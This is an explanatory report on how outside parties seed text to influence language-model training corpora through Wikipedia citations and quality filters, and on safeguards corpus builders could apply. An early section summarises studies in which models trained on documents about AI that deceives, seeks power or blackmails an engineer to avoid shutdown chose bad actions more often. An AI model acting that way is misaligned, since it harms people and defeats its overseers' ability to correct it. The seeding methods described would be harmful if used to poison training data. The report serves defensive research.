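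A chatbot that searches the web might follow a link from a Wikipedia article to a Pravda site on the day an editor adds it, but the link could influence a reference classifier only if a builder later trained a new one. Developers can also block a site from search results at once, while removing its influence from a trained model is much harder.

### Training text about AI

Some seeders, such as those who publish stories about trustworthy AI, hope to influence how models behave as well as how models describe the world. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text can affect model behavior.

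The researchers trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on about 550 billion tokens each. One version used ordinary web text, and another used web text with most discussion of AI removed. The last two used ordinary text plus machine-written documents, including news articles, research papers and science fiction. These documents made up about 1% of the tokens. In one set, AI systems behaved well under pressure, and in the other they deceived people, sought power or otherwise acted badly.

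The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of short scenarios. They based some scenarios on AI safety articles and the rest on textbooks, and wrote the extra documents to match only the first group. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

| Training text | Scenarios from articles | Scenarios from textbooks |
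|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about well-behaved AI had a far larger effect than the others, and the effect extended to scenarios they didn't cover and persisted after further tuning. With instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless, the tuned model trained on those documents chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The tuned model trained on documents about badly behaved AI also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. These results therefore give less support to the fear that hostile fiction will produce hostile models than to the hope that favorable fiction will produce well-behaved ones.

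Choosing between two written options is a simple test, and later experiments have had mixed results on how far the effect extends. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, used 230,000 of the same documents from each set to train a model about the size of o4-mini. The researchers then trained the model to reason about mathematics and code. On the original scenarios, the documents still had the expected effect, though a smaller one. In tests where the model worked on tasks by itself, the type of document made no significant difference on average. On most conversational tests, the two sets of documents led to similar behaviour.

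Anthropic had better results with different documents. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained a model on fictional stories about admirable AI systems and on documents about the constitution, Anthropic's written account of how its Claude models should behave. In a fictional scenario where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, this training reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Improvements from such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues think earlier models fell back on expectations about AI from their pretraining text, probably including science fiction. Blackmail was the only conversational test in which OpenAI's model behaved clearly better after training on text about well-behaved AI than after training on text about badly behaved AI. On one other test, of concern for people's long-term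 well-being, it behaved better after training on the text about badly behaved AI.

Some readers took Anthropic's work as proof that writing about dangerous AI makes AI dangerous. *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition*, a critical forum post, disputes that reading and notes that training on carefully reasoned advice worked better than training on stories. Anthropic's experiments added good examples and did not measure the effect of removing bad ones. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* responds to an earlier experiment with another objection. The researchers had added their documents through fine-tuning, which makes text much more prominent to a model than it would be in the middle of a pretraining corpus. Even simple tuning afterwards removed most of the effect.

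The objection about prominence applies strongly to seeders, who can't control how much of a corpus their text makes up or when a model sees it. Tice and colleagues used about 5 billion tokens of extra documents in the main stage of training, equivalent to nearly 7 million documents of average length. That is about 170 times the number of English Pravda pages in Common Crawl in late 2025, and none of the extra documents had to pass a filter.

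Timing might matter more than volume. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding about 500 million tokens of documents about well-behaved AI only near the end of training. Developers often save text they consider high quality for that stage, and according to Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, some use classifier scores to order the training text. A high score could therefore give a seeder's page more influence than admission to the corpus alone would, but none of these experiments tested that.

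## How corpus builders could make the credential harder to win

Corpus builders can't stop people from writing in a style that a filter scores highly, but they choose the examples used to train it. Several checks on those examples would make a planted citation less likely to affect the filter. Some of these checks come from published research, usually on a related problem, and others are inferences from what is known about how links survive on Wikipedia and how classifiers learn.

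| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Origin of the idea |
|---|---|---|
| Count only citations that have lasted | Spam that editors soon remove, and edits timed to a dump | Published for whole articles, inference for citations |
| Drop blacklisted and deprecated sites | Known poor sources that remain in articles | Inference from Wikipedia's source grades |
| Keep only links inside citations | Official websites and other links that support no statement | Inference, though published tools can extract the links |
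| Limit the examples from each site | One site's template shifting many word weights | Inference from word counts |
| Require citations from unconnected articles | One person adding the same source many times | Published for image captions, inference for citations |
| Compare the page with what the editor cited | Lapsed domains, rewritten pages and error messages | Published for images, inference for text |

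### Waiting for editors to react

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* proposes that Wikimedia hold back each dump for a day. It estimates that this would give editors time to catch about 90% of vandalism, compared with 50% for a five-minute wait.

Links to doubtful sources need a longer wait before they count. Suppose a builder counts only links at least 180 days old. A link to a risky source that lasts 146 days, the median before editors classify such a source, would never qualify. A link to a retracted paper that lasts the median 1,344 days would still qualify for about 39 monthly dumps, compared with 45 without the rule. The rule would delay someone who plants a plausible footnote by only six months.

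There is some evidence that lasting links point to better sources. In *Language-Agnostic Modeling of Source Reliability on Wikipedia*, D'Ignazi, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues (2024) used the edit histories of articles on five topics to calculate 52 measures for each cited site, such as how long its links stayed and who removed them. They then trained a model to predict from these measures whether English Wikipedia's editors had graded the site as reliable or unreliable. With all five topics combined, the model correctly classified 85% of the reliable sites and 82% of the unreliable ones.

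One of the most useful measures was a site's self-permanence in an article:

self-permanence = days the article has cited the site / days since an editor first added it.

A source first added 400 days ago and missing for ten of those days has a self-permanence of 0.975. A spam site that someone added three times in the same period, for a day each time, has a self-permanence of 0.0075. This measure works better than a rule requiring unbroken presence, which would let a vandal restart the count for a legitimate citation by deleting it. It also works better than age alone. In the English articles on climate change, sites that editors added more recently were more likely to be reliable, perhaps because editors have become stricter.

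The model may have succeeded partly because editors remove some sources on the basis of the list's grades. When D'Ignazi and colleagues used only edits from before the list began in 2018, the predictions were less accurate. The signal could therefore be weaker for the many sites that no list covers. Among its mistakes, the model rated ResearchGate, where academics share papers, as reliable, although the list does not. This may be because editors use the site to link to free copies of published research.

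A builder could require a citation to survive a certain number of revisions rather than days, since a link can last for years in an article that nobody edits. Revision counts are also imperfect, because someone who corrects a date in another paragraph may never look at the footnote, and bots make many small changes to references. A stronger test would count only edits by different registered people to the section containing the citation, but it would require the full edit history.

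A version that takes less work would use only two dumps, taken six months apart, and keep the addresses that appear in both. Wikimedia regularly deletes old dumps from its server, so the builder would have to save the first one. The main drawback of any waiting rule is that it excludes the newest sources.

### Removing sites that editors already distrust

Corpus builders could easily check each address against Wikipedia's source grades, but this would change the positive set very little. D'Ignazi and colleagues used a copy of the English list that had 694 blacklisted or deprecated domains, while the articles they collected, in many languages, cited 376,566 different domains.

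The number of affected examples is also small. About 11,000 English articles cited one of the 54 risky domains that Baigutanova and colleagues tracked. If each article had one such link, a uniform draw of 300,000 pages, like the one assumed for RedPajama, would include about 87 of those links. The list of risky domains is now longer, so the number could be higher today. Some discarded links would be legitimate, but losing them would hardly affect the classifier.

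A deprecated newspaper's reports would still score well, because they share vocabulary with other newspapers' reports. To keep them out of the corpus, a builder has to apply the list to the crawled pages as well. DFRLab similarly recommends auditing archives such as Common Crawl for known propaganda and filtering it out before training. Blocking sites by address would still miss copies of their articles elsewhere.

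Outside ratings could cover more sites but might apply a different standard. D'Ignazi and colleagues tried Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets. It had rated only 272 of the 1,156 domains on Wikipedia's list, and the two sets of ratings agreed only weakly. Wikipedia's editors consider Media Bias/Fact Check generally unreliable.

### Using only citations, and capping each site

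Tools for separating citations from other links already exist. *Wikipedia Citations* (Kokash and Colavizza, 2024) describes an open program that takes any Wikipedia dump and extracts the forms editors fill in to cite a source. It found 44.8 million citations in the English edition in February 2024.

Corpus builders could restrict the positive set to pages cited in footnotes. This would exclude the official websites listed at the ends of articles, which are few but are the easiest links for a company to get. It would also exclude some good sources that editors listed without a footnote. A company's sales page could still enter the set if an article cited it for the company's founding date.

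Corpus builders could cap the number of examples from each site, which would limit the influence of sites with thousands of similar pages. To avoid favouring obscure sites, they could draw addresses uniformly and then discard any beyond, say, the tenth from the same site, so that a site with one citation would be no more likely to be drawn than it would be without the cap.

The builder must also decide what counts as one site. A blogging service may host thousands of unrelated writers at one domain. The Wayback Machine holds copies from millions of sites, so the builder needs to trace those addresses to the originals before applying the cap. One owner can also run many domains. Wikipedia linked to 162 Pravda sites in early 2025, and a cap of ten per site would have removed few, if any, of the English edition's 133 links spread among them.

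### What makes two citations independent

Corpus builders could require several citations instead of one, but they would have to come from different editors as well as different articles, because a single person may have added them all. In *I updated the &lt;ref&gt;*, Zagovora, Ulloa and colleagues (2022) traced a scientific paper on Australian estuaries that an editor first cited on Wikipedia in August 2012. By June 2013, 53 articles cited it, and the same editor had added every citation. In 2018 another editor removed 27 of them, though some soon returned. A rule that counted only articles would have treated the paper as widely endorsed.

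*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* applies the same principle when it suggests trusting a pairing of an image and a caption only if it appears on many websites. An attacker would then have to control many sites instead of one.

Requiring each page to have several citations would exclude many pages. In *MegaWika 2*, Barham, May and Van Durme (2025) collected 172 million web citations from Wikipedia in 50 languages, pointing to 87 million different addresses, an average of about two citations per address. Since some pages have a great many, a large share must have only one. A milder rule could require only that several editors have cited the site, whichever of its pages they cited.

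Citations in several language editions of Wikipedia are weak evidence of independent endorsement. *A Comparative Study of Reference Reliability in Multiple Language Editions of Wikipedia* (Baigutanova, Saez-Trumper and colleagues, 2023) compared which articles cited the same source in English and in other languages. The overlap was greater for deprecated and blacklisted sources than for reliable ones. Translation probably explains some of this, since 73% of the Uzbek articles that cited a deprecated or blacklisted source had begun as translations. Counting each language as a separate endorsement could therefore favour the sources a corpus builder wants to exclude.

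### Checking that the page is still the same

For image datasets, *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* proposes publishing a cryptographic hash with each image's address. The hash is a short code calculated from the file, and it changes if any part of the file changes. Anyone who downloads the image later can recalculate the hash and discard the file if the two hashes differ. Several large image datasets have since added hashes.

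The method would reject too many web pages, because menus, advertisements and dates change constantly. Even among images still online after five years, most no longer matched the originals. A builder could instead extract the page's main text, compare it with an archived copy from around the date of the citation, and accept the page if most sentences match. This would catch a gambling site on a lapsed domain, but a seeder could still add a paragraph to an otherwise unchanged article.

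Some citations include a quotation from the source, and Barham and colleagues extract these quotations when they find them. Corpus builders could test the current page by searching it for the quotation. This would take little computation, but it would work only for citations that include one.

The download may not contain the source at all. Barham and colleagues extracted text from only 22 million of 57 million English web citations, and a substantial fraction of the text they obtained across all languages was unusable material such as error messages and requests to subscribe.

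To identify such text, the researchers defined five grades for how well a text represents the intended source. They graded 200 texts by hand, had GPT-4o grade 50,000 more, and trained a smaller model on GPT-4o's grades. The smaller model very accurately reproduced GPT-4o's division between the top two grades and the rest. The grades measure whether the download worked, not whether the source is reliable, so a well-formatted propaganda article could receive the top grade.

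### Datasets that could support the checks

None of these datasets covers every check. Zagovora and colleagues provide the most complete history of citations. They found that by June 2019, editors had permanently deleted 31.8% of all references ever added to the English Wikipedia. *TokTrack* (Flöck, Erdogan and Acosta, 2017) provides an older record of every word. *Wikipedia Citations* (2020), the first version of the citation dataset that Kokash and Colavizza extended, lists the lack of edit histories as a limitation.

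| Dataset | Coverage | What a builder could check | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zagovora and colleagues | 55.5 million references in English, to June 2019 | Survival, and which editors added or removed each reference | Ends in 2019 |
| Baigutanova and colleagues | 4.2 million appearances of graded sources in English, to January 2022 | How long each source lasted before and after grading | Omits sites without a grade |
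| Flöck and colleagues | Every word in English articles, to October 2016 | Survival through individual revisions | Old, and does not single out citations |
| Kokash and Colavizza | Citations from any dump, in English and other European languages | Whether a link is in a citation | One date at a time |
| Barham and colleagues | 172 million web citations in 50 languages | Whether the download worked, and any quotation | Planned release omits the downloaded text |

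Kokash and Colavizza processed English Wikipedia dumps from February 2023 and February 2024. Comparing the two would show which citations were present on both dates, but not whether any had been removed and restored in between.

### Leaving out one site at a time

A builder could also measure how much a site influences the classifier, without having to judge whether its citations are honest. The following audit is an inference from how the classifier works:

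1. Train the classifier on the full positive set and record which crawled pages pass.
2. Remove every positive example from one site and retrain with the same settings and the same random pages.
3. Score the crawled pages again, and list those that have changed sides of the threshold.
4. Repeat the process several times, removing the same number of randomly chosen positive examples, to see how many pages change sides by chance.

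Suppose a positive set has 100 pages, 20 of them from a harbour news website, and is compared with 100 random pages. As a simple stand-in for fastText, each word's weight is the logarithm of the ratio of the share of positive pages that contain it to the share of random pages that do.

| Word | Positive pages | Of these, harbour site | Random pages | Weight with the site | Weight without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
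| vessel | 24 | 20 | 4 | 1.79 | 0.22 |
| council | 30 | 0 | 10 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| said | 60 | 12 | 20 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| free | 10 | 2 | 40 | −1.39 | −1.39 |
| cart | 5 | 1 | 40 | −2.08 | −2.08 |

Without the harbour site, "vessel" appears on 4 of the remaining 80 positive pages, or 5%, so it is barely more common there than on random pages. "Council" gains weight because the 30 pages containing it are now a larger share of the set. The builder then scores five crawled pages, each reduced to four words.

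| Crawled page | Words | Score with the site | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour site's shop | vessel, free, free, cart | 0.318 | 0.239 |
| Another boat dealer | vessel, free, cart, cart | 0.281 | 0.209 |
| Council event page | council, said, free, cart | 0.421 | 0.435 |
| Council gift shop | council, free, cart, cart | 0.248 | 0.258 |
| General shop | free, free, cart, cart | 0.150 | 0.150 |

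At a fixed threshold of 0.25, removing the site makes both boating pages fail and lets the council gift shop pass. If the builder keeps the top three pages instead, the gift shop replaces the other boat dealer, but the harbour site's own shop stays in. The audit should therefore select pages by the same rule the builder uses for the corpus.

In a real positive set, few sites would supply anywhere near a fifth of the examples. The builder could start with the largest suppliers and score only a sample of the crawl. Removing sites one at a time could miss a network of small sites, so the builder should also remove groups of sites that share an owner, a page template or the editor who added their links.

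Leaving out a major news agency might change many results because its reports make up much of what Wikipedia cites, so a large effect doesn't prove manipulation. The builder can use the audit to decide which sites to inspect. The audit can't detect a page that passes by imitating many honest sources, since removing any one site wouldn't lower the page's score much.

### Replacing the label or combining classifiers

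A builder could avoid planted citations by training the filter on a language model's ratings of web pages. The filter would then depend on the wording of the model's instructions and on biases in its ratings, which can include higher scores for encyclopedic style.

Su, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-CC*, combined several classifiers to build a corpus at NVIDIA. They had two language models rate the same sample of about 460,000 web pages for educational value and trained one classifier on each model's ratings. The third was the published fastText classifier from *DataComp-LM*. For each classifier, they ranked all crawled pages and divided them into 20 equal groups, numbered 0 to 19. A page's final score was the highest of its three group numbers:

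S(x) = max(q₁(x), q₂(x), q₃(x)).

The researchers wanted to keep more good text, because each earlier classifier had found only about a tenth of what they considered high quality. Taking the maximum lets a page that one classifier undervalues get in through another, but it also means a seeder has to satisfy only one of the three. If each classifier puts 5% of pages in its top group, the combined top group can contain from 5% to 15% of pages, depending on how much the classifiers agree.

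A builder more worried about manipulation could use the lowest or middle of the three scores. With the lowest, a page would have to score well on all three classifiers, and the top group could never exceed 5%, but the corpus would lose any good page that one classifier misjudged. This variant is an inference, and Su and colleagues had the opposite aim.

Requiring classifiers to agree helps only if they make different mistakes. The two trained on ratings share an underlying model and a sample of pages, and they used similar instructions. Both gave higher scores to pages rewritten in Wikipedia's style. Pairing one of them with a reference classifier might help, because the reference classifier's labels come from a different source. But an encyclopedic rewrite probably raises that classifier's scores too, in which case a seeder could satisfy both with the same rewrite.

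Su and colleagues added a check that doesn't use a classifier to judge quality. They continued training a partly trained model on text from each of the 20 groups, then regrouped them by the model's results on nine tasks. This can show that a whole group is less useful than its score suggests, but it probably wouldn't reveal a few thousand planted pages in a group of hundreds of billions of tokens.

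Pages with high scores skip the pipeline's hand-written rules, because those rules had removed 18% of the text that an educational classifier rated highly. A page that one classifier wrongly scores highly may therefore avoid a second check. The researchers also had a language model rewrite low-scoring pages in the style of Wikipedia, which added 336 billion tokens to the corpus. They prompted the model to remove errors and clutter while keeping useful information, but a false claim in tidy prose could survive the rewriting.

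### The cost to small publishers and languages

The main objection to stricter rules is that they favour established sources. A new local newspaper has had no time to build up old citations, and few Wikipedia editors may ever write about its town. Requiring citations to survive a long time, and requiring several independent ones, would give national newspapers and other large institutions a larger share of the positive set. The reference classifier already scores news higher than blogs and craft sites, and these rules could widen that gap.

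Languages with fewer editors would be at a further disadvantage. In May 2023 the English list of graded sources had 1,156 domains, compared with 211 for Chinese, 60 for Russian and 51 for Swedish. Applying the English list everywhere would impose one community's decisions on others. In their comparison of languages, Baigutanova and colleagues found that Lenta.ru, a Russian online newspaper on the English blacklist, frequently appears in Russian articles. Predicting reliability from edit histories is also harder in small editions. On climate change, the models that D'Ignazi and colleagues trained beat random guessing in every large language they tested but in only 44% of the small ones.

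The objection applies to some safeguards more than others. A cap per site reduces the share of the largest publishers, and checking for error messages favours no particular publisher. Kokash and Colavizza classified 24% of English citations as news, 5% as journal articles and 7% as books. A builder could also use their labels to limit how much of the positive set each type supplies.

A newspaper left out of the positive set can still score well, because the classifier can learn the same vocabulary from other local newspapers. This is less likely for kinds of writing that Wikipedia rarely cites. If a strict rule removes most of the few craft sites in the positive set, there may be no similar examples left to raise the scores of other craft sites.

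D'Ignazi and colleagues found a partial remedy for small languages. They trained one model on all languages together and replaced each measure with its rank within its own dataset, so that a small edition's slower editing did not count against its sources. On average, this worked better than training a separate model for each language. The model still learned from English grades, so local editors would need to check its results.

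The most demanding rules are hard to justify in a pool as large as RedPajama's, where one citation has almost no influence. There, a builder could reasonably keep only links inside citations, remove failed downloads, cap each site and compare two dumps. Small editions have more to gain from requiring independent citations, since each link counts for more, but they have fewer editors to supply them. Before adopting such a rule, a builder could run the old and new classifiers on pages grouped by topic and type of author, as Lucy and colleagues did, and see whose pages the change removes.
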